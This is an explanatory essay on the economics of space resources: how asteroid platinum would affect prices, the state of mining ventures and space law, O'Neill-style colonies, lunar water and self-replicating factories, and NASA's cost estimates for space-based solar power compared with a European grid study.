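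Cheaper launches would make little difference, because transport accounts for only about 6 percent of the mission's cost. Most of the rest is the spacecraft. Hein and his colleagues also consider an optimistic case, based on mass-produced communications satellites, in which construction costs $10,000 a kilogram and development only $75 million. In that case, the first mission pays for the whole development programme. These cases leave out interest. With interest at 10 percent a year, the conservative venture would take more than eight years to recover its costs instead of five and a half.

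### Why a large delivery lowers the price

The calculations so far use a constant platinum price, however much the miner sells. Hein and colleagues also modeled a price that falls as the miner sells more. They started from averages for 2013 to 2017, when the world bought about 255 tonnes of platinum a year at $40,449 a kilogram. Demand for platinum is inelastic, meaning that buyers buy little more when the price falls. In one of their cases, each extra tonne lowers the price by $500 a kilogram, so the price has to fall by about 3 percent for buyers to take 1 percent more.

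The table applies that slope to deliveries of different sizes, assuming that producers on Earth do not cut their output.

| Asteroid platinum sold in a year | Price per kilogram | Miner's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,400 | none |
| 10 tonnes | $35,400 | $354 million |
| 23.6 tonnes (Elvis's 100-metre asteroid) | $28,600 | $676 million |
| 40 tonnes | $20,400 | $818 million |
| 60 tonnes | $10,400 | $627 million |

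In this estimate, a delivery of about a tenth of a year's production lowers the price of platinum by 29 percent. Elvis thought that this amount, which one good asteroid would provide, was too small to flood the market. Revenue peaks at about $820 million a year, at sales of 40 tonnes. The estimate assumes a straight-line relation between price and quantity, which is unreliable at very low prices, and over a longer period cheap platinum would attract new uses. A real cargo would also contain all six platinum-group metals, so less of it would be platinum, but some of the other markets are tiny, such as rhodium, of which mines produce only 20 to 30 tonnes a year.

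The same problem is far worse for the most famous valuation in asteroid mining, which puts the metal in Psyche, a large body in the asteroid belt, at $10 quintillion. That is more than 80,000 times the annual output of the world economy, so nobody could pay it. The figure is an estimated mass of metal multiplied by its price on Earth. Psyche has a mass of about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ tonnes. If half of that is iron, it equals more than 7 million years of mining at the current rate, and iron would become almost worthless long before anyone sold it all. The valuation also ignores the cost of extraction and transport, and Psyche may contain a good deal of rock. A NASA spacecraft should reach it in mid-2029, according to Sarfo (2023).

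### Who gains from cheaper platinum

A lower platinum price hurts the miner but helps everyone who buys the metal. When 23.6 tonnes arrive in the example above, buyers save $11,800 a kilogram on the 255 tonnes they would have bought anyway. Including the benefit of the extra metal, their total gain is about $3.1 billion. The miner's revenue, only $676 million, greatly understates this gain.

But most of that gain comes at the expense of mines and recyclers on Earth, which lose $3.0 billion because they sell the same amount at a lower price. The gains and losses of the three groups add up to a net benefit of about $815 million before the cost of the missions. On Hein's conservative figures, bringing back 23.6 tonnes would take about five missions and cost around $865 million, excluding development costs. The world as a whole would therefore be slightly worse off, even though platinum would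 be much cheaper.

Producers on Earth might respond by closing their least profitable mines. Hein and his colleagues find that the asteroid miner makes a profit if every kilogram from space displaces a full kilogram from Earth, because the price then doesn't fall. They consider that unlikely, and find that the business is profitable in only a narrow range of other conditions. Full displacement would also leave buyers with no more platinum than before, so the benefit to Earth would be whatever it saved by mining less, including the pollution it avoided.

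*Mining in space could spur sustainable growth* (Fleming, Lange and colleagues, 2023) focuses on that environmental benefit. Economic growth models usually treat Earth as a closed economy, where using more metal means mining more of it here and accepting the damage. Fleming and his colleagues add space as a second source of metal. Space mining gets cheaper over time, while environmental damage adds to the cost of mining on Earth, so it eventually makes sense to switch. They find that space could become the main source of some metals within 30 to 40 years, allowing metal use to keep growing with less harm to the environment.

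Fleming and colleagues' argument depends on costs in space continuing to fall. They point to a twentyfold drop in launch costs over a decade, but launch is a small part of the cost in Hein's conservative case. A machine that can mine and refine metal by itself is more expensive, and there is no record of its cost falling because nobody has built one. Their argument also requires mining companies to pay for the damage they cause on Earth. Without a tax or regulation requiring this, being cleaner gives asteroid metal no price advantage.

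### Attempts so far

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back 121 grams of the asteroid Bennu for $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. That is about $10 billion a kilogram, or 200,000 times the price Elvis used for platinum. A commercial miner should do far better, because OSIRIS-REx was a scientific mission to a carbon-rich asteroid and NASA was not trying to collect as much as possible. But the miner would need to cut the cost per kilogram by a factor of many thousands, and refine the metal as well.

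The first companies that tried to mine asteroids did not reach one. Planetary Resources, backed by Google co-founder Larry Page, launched small test satellites before it ran short of money, and the blockchain company ConsenSys bought it in 2018. Deep Space Industries turned to making thrusters for small satellites, and Bradford Space bought it in 2019. Each had lost millions of dollars on asteroid mining, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in the Orange County Business Journal.

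AstroForge, founded in 2022, has tried to keep its early missions cheap enough that it can afford to lose them. It built its Odin spacecraft in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and launched it in February 2025 alongside a commercial Moon lander. Odin was to fly past 2022 OB5, an asteroid about 100 metres across, and check whether it was metallic. Snowden recalls in *Odin't*, the company's account of the failure, that AstroForge gave the mission a 30 percent chance of success. Several ground stations malfunctioned or had the wrong settings in the first hours. An amateur radio operator in Germany picked up a signal from Odin, but AstroForge soon lost contact. Its leading explanation is that the solar panels did not open fully, a problem that had shown up in testing before launch.

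AstroForge's second asteroid mission, DeepSpace-2, costs about $10 million and uses a 200-kilogram spacecraft with electric thrusters. When Aerospace America covered the spacecraft's assembly in June 2026, AstroForge had about 28 possible targets and still expected to launch that year. It now lists the launch for 2027. In 2025 Snowden described a landing to measure platinum-group metals on the surface, but AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* page lists a flyby to take pictures instead.

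Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that AstroForge has a separate mission planned for 2027, Autonomy-1, which is meant to operate without any commands from the ground. That would reduce the need for ground stations like those that failed during the Odin mission. Autonomy-1 is due to fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's new Nova rocket, which adds to the risk. Another startup, Karman+, hopes to dig up kilograms of asteroid material on a 2027 mission, but it is looking for water and will not bring anything back.

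AstroForge's chief executive expects mining missions before the end of the decade, according to Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft*. The company advertises profit margins of about 85 percent, compared with 7 percent for mines on Earth. With margins that high, mining could stay profitable even if the price of platinum halved, but the margins depend on costs that AstroForge cannot yet know because it has never reached an asteroid. The Space Review reports that the company's representative asked the government at a 2025 congressional hearing to act as buyer of last resort, which would shift some of the price risk to taxpayers.

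### Who owns the metal

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space by declaring sovereignty, by using it or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. But it does not mention metal already mined. Under one interpretation, mining is like fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. Under the opposing interpretation, removing and selling part of an asteroid is itself a way of appropriating it. A Universe Today article on the Fleming study concludes that the treaty may or may not stop companies from mining.

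The United States adopted the first interpretation in a 2015 law. An American citizen or company that extracts a resource from an asteroid may own, transport and sell it, subject to the country's international obligations. In the same law, the United States disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

A right to the extracted metal does not include a right to the asteroid. A company could spend years finding one of the ten ore-bearing asteroids Elvis estimates, then arrive to find a competitor already mining it. Elvis suggests that knowing which asteroids contain ore could become valuable intellectual property, so companies have a reason to keep it secret. AstroForge did not name the target of its Odin spacecraft until shortly before launch, which annoyed scientists.

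The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, address part of this problem. They state that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation, and they provide for temporary "safety zones" in which operators notify one another and try to avoid interference. More than 50 countries have signed, but Russia and China have not, and the accords are not legally binding. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to share the benefits. Few countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan have proposed limiting how much of the solar system people may use, but none of these agreements sets such a limit.

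A working group of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is now discussing the question. It is drafting recommended principles for resource activities and is due to finish in 2027. The committee works by consensus, so any text has to satisfy both the countries that already allow private ownership and those that want a share of the proceeds. Even if adopted, the principles would not be binding, and a company that brought platinum to Earth would still depend on national law for its right to sell it.

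## Moving industry and people off Earth

Platinum-group metals may be the only asteroid metals valuable enough to ship to Earth. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed moving people and factories to the raw materials instead. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he estimated that nearly all industry could leave Earth within a century, and that humanity could eventually grow to 20,000 times its size at the time. He had begun the calculations in 1969, almost as a joke, as an exercise for his keenest first-year students.

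### O'Neill's colonies

O'Neill thought people should settle in free space rather than on planets. They would live inside pairs of hollow cylinders, standing on the inner walls while rotation took the place of gravity. Mirrors would reflect sunlight through long windows and move to create day and night. The largest cylinders he proposed were 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, and a pair would house between 200,000 and 20 million people.

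The first colony would be much smaller, with cylinders 1 kilometre long and room for 10,000 people. O'Neill thought it could be ready by 1988. It would be built at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from Earth and the Moon. Of its 500,000 tonnes, 98 percent would come from the Moon, because moving a kilogram to L5 from there takes less than 5 percent of the energy needed from Earth.

An electric launcher, now usually called a mass driver, would throw the material off the Moon. A magnetic track accelerates a bucket holding 9 kilograms at 288 metres per second squared, about 29 times Earth's gravity. The bucket reaches the Moon's escape speed of 2.4 kilometres per second after about eight seconds and 10 kilometres of track. It then brakes, releases its load and returns for another. At one load a second, the launcher moves about 750 tonnes a day without propellant.

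O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme. Each colony could then build another in about six years. But the colonists needed something to sell to Earth, and in 1974 he could suggest only special crystals and titanium products. In *The Futurist*, O'Neill (1976) proposed that they serve a much bigger market by building satellites to collect solar power and beam it to the ground.

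### Which assumptions failed

NASA examined the plan in a 1975 summer study. *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, the study's chapter on costs, estimates that a colony for 10,000 people would cost $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars, or about $1.2 trillion today. Transport accounts for $114.3 billion of the 1975 figure. To protect against cosmic rays, the study added a 10-million-tonne shield of lunar material, which had twenty times the mass of O'Neill's whole colony. He had expected the air, soil and steel to give enough protection.

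Other estimates varied widely. *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976) lists three from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, ranging from $140 billion to $260 billion. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated $64.5 billion, or $147.7 billion with interest at 10 percent a year. Interest matters a great deal for a project that earns nothing for decades. In the NASA study, power sales would exceed costs by only 2 percent at a 10 percent discount rate, so a small overrun would have meant a loss.

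Launches cost far more than O'Neill had expected. His 1977 book *The High Frontier* assumed a Space Shuttle flight would cost $10 million, according to the article about him on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. NASA charged commercial customers at least $38 million in 1981, a subsidised price, and one accounting in 1985 put the full cost as high as $180 million. Energy also became cheaper in the 1980s, which removed much of the reason to buy power from space. The Space Review adds that better solar cells help solar farms on Earth just as much as satellites.

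Some of the 1970s assumptions now look better than they did then. The NASA study relied on a heavy rocket that would carry cargo to low Earth orbit for $200 a kilogram, about $1,200 in today's money. Falcon 9 still costs more than twice that, but SpaceX is aiming for about $185 a kilogram with Starship. The designers also expected to bring hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen from Earth, but scientists have since found all three in ice at the Moon's poles.

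### Moving heavy industry

Jeff Bezos, founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, has revived O'Neill's idea with more emphasis on protecting Earth. He wants heavy industry to move into space so that Earth stays a pleasant place to live. The World Economic Forum's *Billionaire investors like Jeff Bezos are deadly serious about space mining* quotes him as saying in 2019 that humanity will run out of energy on Earth and that "this is just arithmetic".

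Supplying 6,000 terawatts with the solar panels Binder designed would require covering all of Earth's land. Energy use would reach that level in about 195 years if it grew by 3 percent a year, or in about 415 years at its recent growth rate of 1.4 percent. Moving existing factories off Earth would delay this only briefly. If industry uses 40 percent of the world's energy and all industry left tomorrow, growth of 1.4 percent a year in everything else would bring energy use on Earth back to today's level in 37 years. Lasting relief would require energy use on Earth to stop growing.

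Heavy goods are also poorly suited to production in space if the customers stay on Earth. An object falling from the distance of the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres per second, with 60 megajoules of energy per kilogram, nearly all of which turns into heat. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes only about 20 megajoules. The heat released by lunar steel on its way down would therefore be about three times the energy needed to make it on Earth, though people would be spared the pollution. Moving industry makes more sense if its customers are in space too, or if its product weighs nothing.

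### Water and propellant

Water is the most likely first product for customers in space. Crews can drink it, and electricity can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket engines. In How We Get To Next's *Asteroid Mining Will Come Too Late to Save Our Planet*, the planetary physicist Philip Metzger predicts that asteroid miners will start with water because the cost of space travel depends so much on propellant. Like iron, water is far too cheap on Earth to be worth bringing back from space, but in orbit it competes only with water launched from Earth.

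Water from Earth gets more expensive the further it has to go, because the trip takes more propellant. The NASA study estimated that delivering one tonne to the Moon's surface takes eight tonnes in low Earth orbit, or 3.3 tonnes if the spacecraft can refill with oxygen made in space.

A rough example shows when lunar water would be cheaper. Suppose a company builds an ice-mining plant for $100,000 a kilogram, which is between Hein's two figures for asteroid-mining spacecraft. The plant produces eight times its own mass in water each year, close to the NASA study's assumption for processing plants, and lasts ten years, so each kilogram of plant yields 80 kilograms of water. Landing a kilogram of plant on the Moon costs 8 × $2,700, or $21,600, at Falcon 9's price. The water therefore costs ($100,000 + $21,600)/80, or about $1,500 a kilogram. If tankers burn half the water on the way to low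 Earth orbit, the water delivered there costs about $3,000 a kilogram.

| Cost of a kilogram of water | At $2,700 a kilogram to orbit | At $185 a kilogram to orbit |
|---|---|---|
| From Earth, in low Earth orbit | $2,700 | $185 |
| From the Moon, in low Earth orbit | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| From Earth, on the Moon | $21,600 | $1,500 |
| From the Moon, on the Moon | $1,500 | $1,300 |

At today's launch price, lunar water is much cheaper than water shipped from Earth for use on the Moon, and roughly competitive in low Earth orbit. At the price SpaceX hopes for, it is far too expensive to compete in low orbit and barely worth producing even for use on the Moon. Cheaper launches reduce the cost of water from Earth by 93 percent but the cost of lunar water by only about 17 percent, because most of the cost of lunar water comes from building the plant. The example also leaves out interest, staff and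 the tankers themselves, which would make lunar water more expensive.

If the plant cost only $10,000 a kilogram, water made on the Moon would cost about $140 a kilogram there, a tenth of the price of water brought from Earth, even with cheap launches. In low Earth orbit it would still cost about $290, more than the $185 for water from Earth. So the best market for lunar water is on the Moon or far from Earth, where there are few customers yet.

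Asteroids are a less convenient source of material for O'Neill's colonies than the Moon. According to NASA's *Space Settlements*, the full report of the 1975 study, travelling between L5 and the asteroids takes a velocity change of 10 to 11 kilometres per second, about four times as much as between L5 and the Moon. The study's designers therefore expected to use asteroids at first mainly for elements that the Moon lacks.

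### Factories that build factories

Since most of the cost is in the machinery, it would help to make the machinery in space as well. A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can build copies of itself from local material and energy. In 1980 another NASA summer study concluded that such machines were possible in theory and outlined a 100-tonne lunar factory, including 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. Computer chips are the hardest parts to make locally because the equipment that produces them is heavy and complex.

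*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set has a mass of 7.7 tonnes, uses 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of lunar soil into 4 kilograms of parts an hour. It includes excavators, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. These machines build a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy because its alloys are poor. Each later generation is more capable and needs fewer imports.

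| Generation | New capability | Electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, solar cells | None |
| 2 | More output, then plastics and simple electronic parts | Very little |
| 3 | Circuit boards, with imported chips | 90% |
| 4 | Large equipment, including chip-making machines | 95% |
| 5 | Computer chips | 99% |
| 6 | Everything it needs | 100% |

In the fast version, people land 41 tonnes of equipment in total, and the sixth generation has a mass of 40,000 tonnes and includes up to 100,000 robots. In the slow version, they land only 12 tonnes over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Either way, the industry can then expand without further supplies from Earth and send its own machines to the asteroid belt.

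The fast version is very optimistic. Growing from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 takes just over twelve doublings, or about one a year if each generation lasts two years. That is as fast as Binder thinks a fully automated economy on Earth could grow with present manufacturing methods. The lunar machines would have to match it with poor alloys and with sunlight only 70 percent of the time. With sunlight 40 percent of the time, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large. The printers also have to make half a kilogram of parts an hour. Metzger and his colleagues cite commercial machines that made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. They suggest casting most parts in moulds instead.

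Their model leaves out the cost of developing the equipment and paying the remote operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a crewed outpost and the development of the industrial hardware would together cost less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. Those countries could afford this if they agreed on it, but no one has tested the estimate by running even a small mine, refinery and workshop together on the Moon.

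Cheap launches make it less urgent to produce everything locally. Electronics make up about 5 percent of the first machines' mass. At that proportion, a 40,000-tonne industry would need about 2,000 tonnes of electronics. Landing them would cost about $43 billion at Falcon 9's price but only $3 billion at SpaceX's target price for Starship. That cost would still double each time the industry doubled in size, so Metzger and his colleagues are right that chips would eventually have to come from space if growth continued.

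### The lunar plans of 2026

*Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan in SpaceX's share prospectus for lunar factories that would make satellites for AI computing. The factories would use local materials, though SpaceX intends to keep importing the chips from Earth, and a mass driver like O'Neill's would launch the satellites. In an August 2026 call with investors, Musk said this would happen "faster than you think" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). In the prospectus, however, SpaceX warns that its lunar projects are at an early stage, rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable.

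Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science whom Kovac interviewed, thinks the factories would make economic sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. He is wrong about fuel, since propellant makes up only around 1 percent of Falcon 9's list price. The stronger argument for lunar manufacturing is that a mass driver could launch satellites without using up a rocket or keeping one occupied, though it would have to launch a great many of them to pay for the factories.

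SpaceX also hopes to mine and export "rare materials" from the Moon, where it estimates there are more than a million tonnes of them. Meyerson (2026), in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let's Get Ready For Hyperdrive*, takes the phrase to mean helium-3, a form of helium that might fuel fusion reactors and is useful for cooling quantum computers. His company, Interlune, plans to mine it and has announced a $300 million sale. Like platinum, helium-3 might be valuable enough to bring home, but there are no fusion reactors to use it yet.

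NASA's plans are more modest and better funded. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver cargo to the Moon. According to Osmonbekov, NASA wants to build up power, transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, then make its base there suitable for long stays. Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026) reports that NASA is also developing a nuclear-powered rover to look for resources near the south pole, including in permanently dark areas where scientists expect ice. The rover's findings will matter to anyone planning to sell lunar water.

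NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants ten robotic cargo missions a year for three years, starting in 2027. *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* notes that the landers Intuitive Machines sent in 2024 and 2025 both tipped over. *After Blue Origin's Huge Explosion, Will It Be Able To Launch* (Mogg, 2026) reports that a destructive test of the New Glenn rocket put the date of Blue Origin's first lunar mission in doubt.

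Blue Origin is also working on power for the base. *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity* (Dossett, 2026) describes a 20-metre solar tower that would supply just over 10 kilowatts. Metzger's first set of machines would need about six of these towers. Payload's *NASA Funds 11 Next-Gen Space Projects* reports that NASA has awarded the company $34.7 million for Blue Alchemist, a process for making solar cells from lunar soil. The process would cover one of those machines' tasks, but a factory also needs to dig, refine metal, print parts and repair itself.

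### Objections to settlement

O'Neill hoped that emigration would relieve crowding on Earth. In his worst case, Earth's population reached 16.5 billion around 2050, and colonists then left so quickly that it fell to 1.2 billion in under 30 years. At least 15.3 billion people would have to leave, or 1.4 million a day, not counting anyone born in the meantime.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that space cannot relieve population pressure on Earth. Although growth has slowed, the world still gains roughly 70 million people a year, so a ship carrying 100 passengers would have to leave every 45 seconds just to stop the increase. The emigrants would also need homes. The colony in the NASA study, including its shield, has a mass of more than 1,000 tonnes per resident. Housing 70 million more people a year at that rate would take over 70 billion tonnes of material annually,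 compared with the roughly 100 billion tonnes people now extract from Earth. Larger habitats would need less material per person, but still far too much.

O'Neill's best reply is that a large population in space doesn't depend on mass emigration, because colonists would have children and build more colonies. That could eventually produce a civilisation much larger than Earth's, but it would not make Earth less crowded. Falling birth rates are a far cheaper way to reduce crowding, and O'Neill hoped they would slow population growth.

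The Weinersmiths also doubt that people can yet live in space without constant help from Earth. A closed habitat has to recycle its air, water and nutrients through plants, animals and microbes. The NASA study listed how to do this as a critical gap in knowledge and budgeted $1 billion for research. The best-known trial since then is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991. Oxygen fell from about 21 percent of its air to 14 percent, and the managers had to pump in more. The International Space Station recycles most of its water, but its food still comes from Earth.

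It is also unclear whether people can safely have children in space. *Space Settlement An Easier Way*, a paper by later supporters of O'Neill's idea, defines a settlement as a place where people raise children, unlike a space station or a hotel. No one has conceived or raised a child in space, and the effects of low gravity and radiation are largely unknown. A rotating, shielded habitat would avoid much of this problem, which gives O'Neill's cylinders an advantage over towns on the Moon or Mars. The Weinersmiths favour doing the biological research first and settling in large numbers later. This seems sensible, because nothing on Earth depends on having a colony soon.

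Even a colony with perfect recycling would need complex goods from Earth, because ten thousand people cannot run all the industries behind a computer chip or a modern medicine. O'Neill expected to import computers, and the NASA study allowed 100 kilograms of imports per person each year. By the study's estimate, delivering one tonne to L5 requires launching four tonnes to low orbit, so freight would cost about $1.1 million per person each year at Falcon 9's price, or $74,000 at SpaceX's goal. A rich colony might afford the lower figure. But it would still depend on supplies from Earth, so it could not serve as an independent refuge for a long time.

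Metzger and his colleagues would avoid most of these problems by sending robots first. Robots need no food, air or gravity, and people could follow once the robots had built somewhere for them to live. The plan is convincing for industry, but it leaves little reason to move large numbers of people.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker objects to the ambition itself in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critique of technology billionaires' visions of the future. He argues that endless growth is impossible in space as well as on Earth. At 3 percent growth a year, energy use would match the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years. Space therefore doesn't permit growth forever, but a thousand years of growth would still be worth having if growth were otherwise a good idea.

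### What Earth would gain

A factory on the Moon would close one on Earth only if it took over that factory's customers, so moving industry off Earth might not produce the cleaner planet that Bezos and O'Neill both promise. Most lunar products would go to customers in space, who use very little of what Earth produces. Musk expects Starship to launch a million tonnes a year one day, and perhaps 10 million. Even if all 10 million tonnes were iron from Earth, and lunar factories supplied it instead, they would replace only 0.6 percent of the iron in the ore now mined each year.

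The gain could be larger if new industries developed in space instead of on Earth, especially ones that use a lot of energy and send back only information or electricity. That would take a long time. Metzger, a leading researcher on how a space industry might start, told How We Get To Next that asteroid mining would make no significant difference to Earth's problems in the next few decades.

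## Beaming solar power from orbit to the ground

Electricity is easier to export from space than steel or platinum because it has no mass and needs no heat shield on the way down. In 1968 Peter Glaser, an engineer at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, proposed satellites that would collect sunlight and send the energy to Earth as microwaves. He wanted them in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. Earth's shadow would cover them for less than 1 percent of the year, so they could supply power almost continuously.

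The US Department of Energy and NASA worked out a reference design for solar power satellites in the late 1970s. It called for 60 satellites, each with a solar array 10 kilometres long and 5 wide and a transmitting antenna 1 kilometre across. Each would deliver 5 gigawatts, as much as about five large nuclear reactors, and have a mass of 34,000 to 51,000 tonnes, depending on the type of solar cell. *Space-Based Solar Power*, a NASA study by Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues (2024), reports that the estimate for a demonstration alone was $1 trillion. When NASA looked at the idea again in the 1990s, it estimated that the first commercial kilowatt would cost $250 billion.

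### From sunlight to the grid

A power satellite's solar cells turn sunlight into electricity, and its transmitters turn the electricity into microwaves. A rectenna on the ground (a mesh of small antennas with rectifiers attached) turns the microwaves back into electricity. Nobody has measured the losses in a complete system. The table uses NASA's assumption for the solar cells and plausible round figures for most of the other steps.

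| Step | Efficiency | Left from 100 watts of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | 35% | 35.0 |
| Wiring on the satellite | 95% | 33.3 |
| Electricity to microwaves | 70% | 23.3 |
| Passage through the atmosphere | 98% | 22.8 |
| Share of the beam that hits the receiver | 84% | 19.2 |
| Microwaves to electricity | 80% | 15.3 |
| Connection to the grid | 95% | 14.6 |

About 15 percent of the sunlight that hits the panels reaches the grid. One of NASA's designs has 11.5 square kilometres of panels and delivers 2 gigawatts, which implies 13 percent if the panels receive sunlight at its normal strength. The 1970s design would have delivered about 7 percent, mainly because its cells were half as efficient.

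These losses use up much of the advantage of being in orbit. Sunlight there provides about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. But less than half of what the cells produce reaches the grid, so a panel in orbit supplies only about three times as much electricity as the same panel in a desert. To compete, it must cost no more to build, launch, assemble and repair than three desert panels and their batteries.

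### Why the antennas are so large

Every beam spreads as it travels, however well engineers aim it. Waves of length λ from a round transmitter of diameter Dₜ form a bright central spot, whose edge is at an angle of 1.22λ/Dₜ from the middle of the beam. At a distance d, the spot therefore has a radius of 1.22λd/Dₜ. A receiver that just covers it has a diameter Dᵣ of twice that, so

Dₜ × Dᵣ ≈ 2.44λd.

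The spot contains about 84 percent of the power, which is the figure in the table. At 2.45 gigahertz, the frequency microwave ovens use, the wavelength is 12.2 centimetres. A transmitter 1 kilometre across in geostationary orbit needs a receiver 10.7 kilometres across at this frequency. At 5.8 gigahertz, the other common choice, the receiver could be 4.5 kilometres across.

The formula does not include power, so a satellite that delivered a thousandth as much electricity would need antennas just as large. There is therefore no cheap, small version of Glaser's design. Designers also cannot make up for the size by sending unlimited power. The 1970s team limited the centre of the beam to 230 watts per square metre, about a quarter of the strength of noon sunlight, to avoid disturbing the upper atmosphere. That is too weak to burn people but well above the usual safety limits for continuous exposure,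 so operators would have to keep the public out of the beam.

The receiver would also save less than half the land that solar panels need for the same power. NASA's 6-kilometre rectenna would deliver 2 gigawatts, or 72 watts per square metre, while Binder expects 40 from solar panels at a sunny site. Rain and most sunlight would pass through the mesh, however, so people could still use some of the land beneath it.

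Infrared light has a wavelength about 100,000 times shorter than that of these microwaves, so a laser in geostationary orbit with a lens 1 metre across could light a spot about 90 metres wide on the ground. This makes small satellites possible, but clouds block infrared.

### NASA's cost estimate

Rodgers and her colleagues estimated the cost of two designs for a first full-scale plant that would start operating in 2050 and run for 30 years. The "heliostat swarm" uses movable mirrors to keep sunlight on its panels all day. The "planar array" is a simpler flat panel with solar cells on one side and transmitters on the other. It cannot turn to follow the Sun, so it produces power only 60 percent of the time.

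| | Heliostat swarm | Planar array |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites needed for 2 gigawatts | 1 | 5 |
| Total mass | 5,900 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Launches over the plant's life | 2,321 | 3,960 |
| Total cost | $276 billion | $434 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | $0.61 | $1.59 |
| Greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour | 27 grams | 40 grams |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour with combined improvements | $0.04 | $0.08 |
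| Greenhouse gases with combined improvements | 4 grams | 4 grams |

Alternatives on the ground, including solar farms with storage, cost $0.02 to $0.05 a kilowatt-hour in the 2050 projections that NASA used. Power from space would therefore cost 12 to 80 times as much. Its emissions would be similar to those of the alternatives, at 13 to 43 grams a kilowatt-hour. However, that estimate leaves out the effects of rocket exhaust in the upper atmosphere, which are probably worse than those of the same gases released at ground level.

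Launches make up 71 percent of the swarm's cost, even though NASA assumed a price of only $1,000 a kilogram to low orbit, before a bulk discount. A Starship carrying 100 tonnes cannot reach geostationary orbit without refuelling, so each shipload takes 13 launches, 12 of them to bring propellant. Each satellite takes 59 shiploads, and the whole satellite must be launched three times because the hardware lasts only ten years. That comes to about 2,300 launches per satellite.

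Electric thrusters would reduce the cost of the swarm's electricity the most, by 63 percent. They use so little propellant that the refuelling launches become unnecessary, but the trip from low orbit would take four months instead of one. Halving the launch price would save 36 percent, making the hardware last 15 years would save 26 percent, and raising solar cell efficiency to 50 percent would save 25 percent. None of these changes is enough by itself, and even free launches would leave the cost at about $0.18 a kilowatt-hour.

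The $0.04 in the table requires all of these changes, plus cheaper assembly robots and faster learning in the factories. Some of the conditions are modest. The launch price would be $500 a kilogram, well above SpaceX's target of about $185. Satellites in geostationary orbit already last 15 years, and many use electric thrusters.

The manufacturing assumptions are harder to accept. The swarm has 1.46 million modules, and the first costs $1 million. In the original estimate, each doubling of production lowers the unit cost by 25 percent, so the last module costs about $2,800. The improved case assumes 30 percent, which lowers the last module's cost to about $700. NASA reports that 18 to 20 percent is most common in manufacturing, and at that rate the last module would cost $10,000 or more. Robots would then have to assemble the modules into a structure with 14 times the mass of the International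 Space Station, with each robot adding one module every 40 minutes.

Energy is a much smaller obstacle than money. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which contains about 50 terajoules. Launching the swarm once, with refuelling, would use as much energy as the swarm delivers in seven months. With electric thrusters, the launches would use less than three weeks' worth, though making the hardware would add to that.

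### Space power in a European grid

In *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization* (*Joule*, 2025), Che, Liu and He reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same designs. They modelled the electricity system of 33 European countries, balancing supply and demand in three-hour steps over a year to find the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and transmission lines. For 2050, they required zero carbon emissions and ran the model with and without power satellites.

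The heliostat swarm lowers the total cost of the system by 7 to 15 percent. Depending on the cost of wind and solar, the modelled system includes between 281 and 445 gigawatts of it, or about 140 to 220 satellites, but never includes the planar array. The swarm could cut Europe's renewable energy needs by 80 percent, according to King's College London's *Solar panels in space could cut Europe's renewable energy needs by 80%* (2025). Battery use also falls by up to 78 percent. Europe would still need hydrogen storage, because demand peaks in winter and the satellites' output hardly changes over the year.

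The studies disagree mainly because they use different costs. Che and colleagues assume the swarm will cost $3,168 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050, which is NASA's figure with all the improvements combined. They use NASA's original estimate, $44,642 per kilowatt, as the cost in 2020. But NASA made that estimate for a plant starting up in 2050 and assumed launches far cheaper than today's, and it did not predict that the further improvements would happen. When Che and colleagues run their model with the higher cost, the result includes no satellites.

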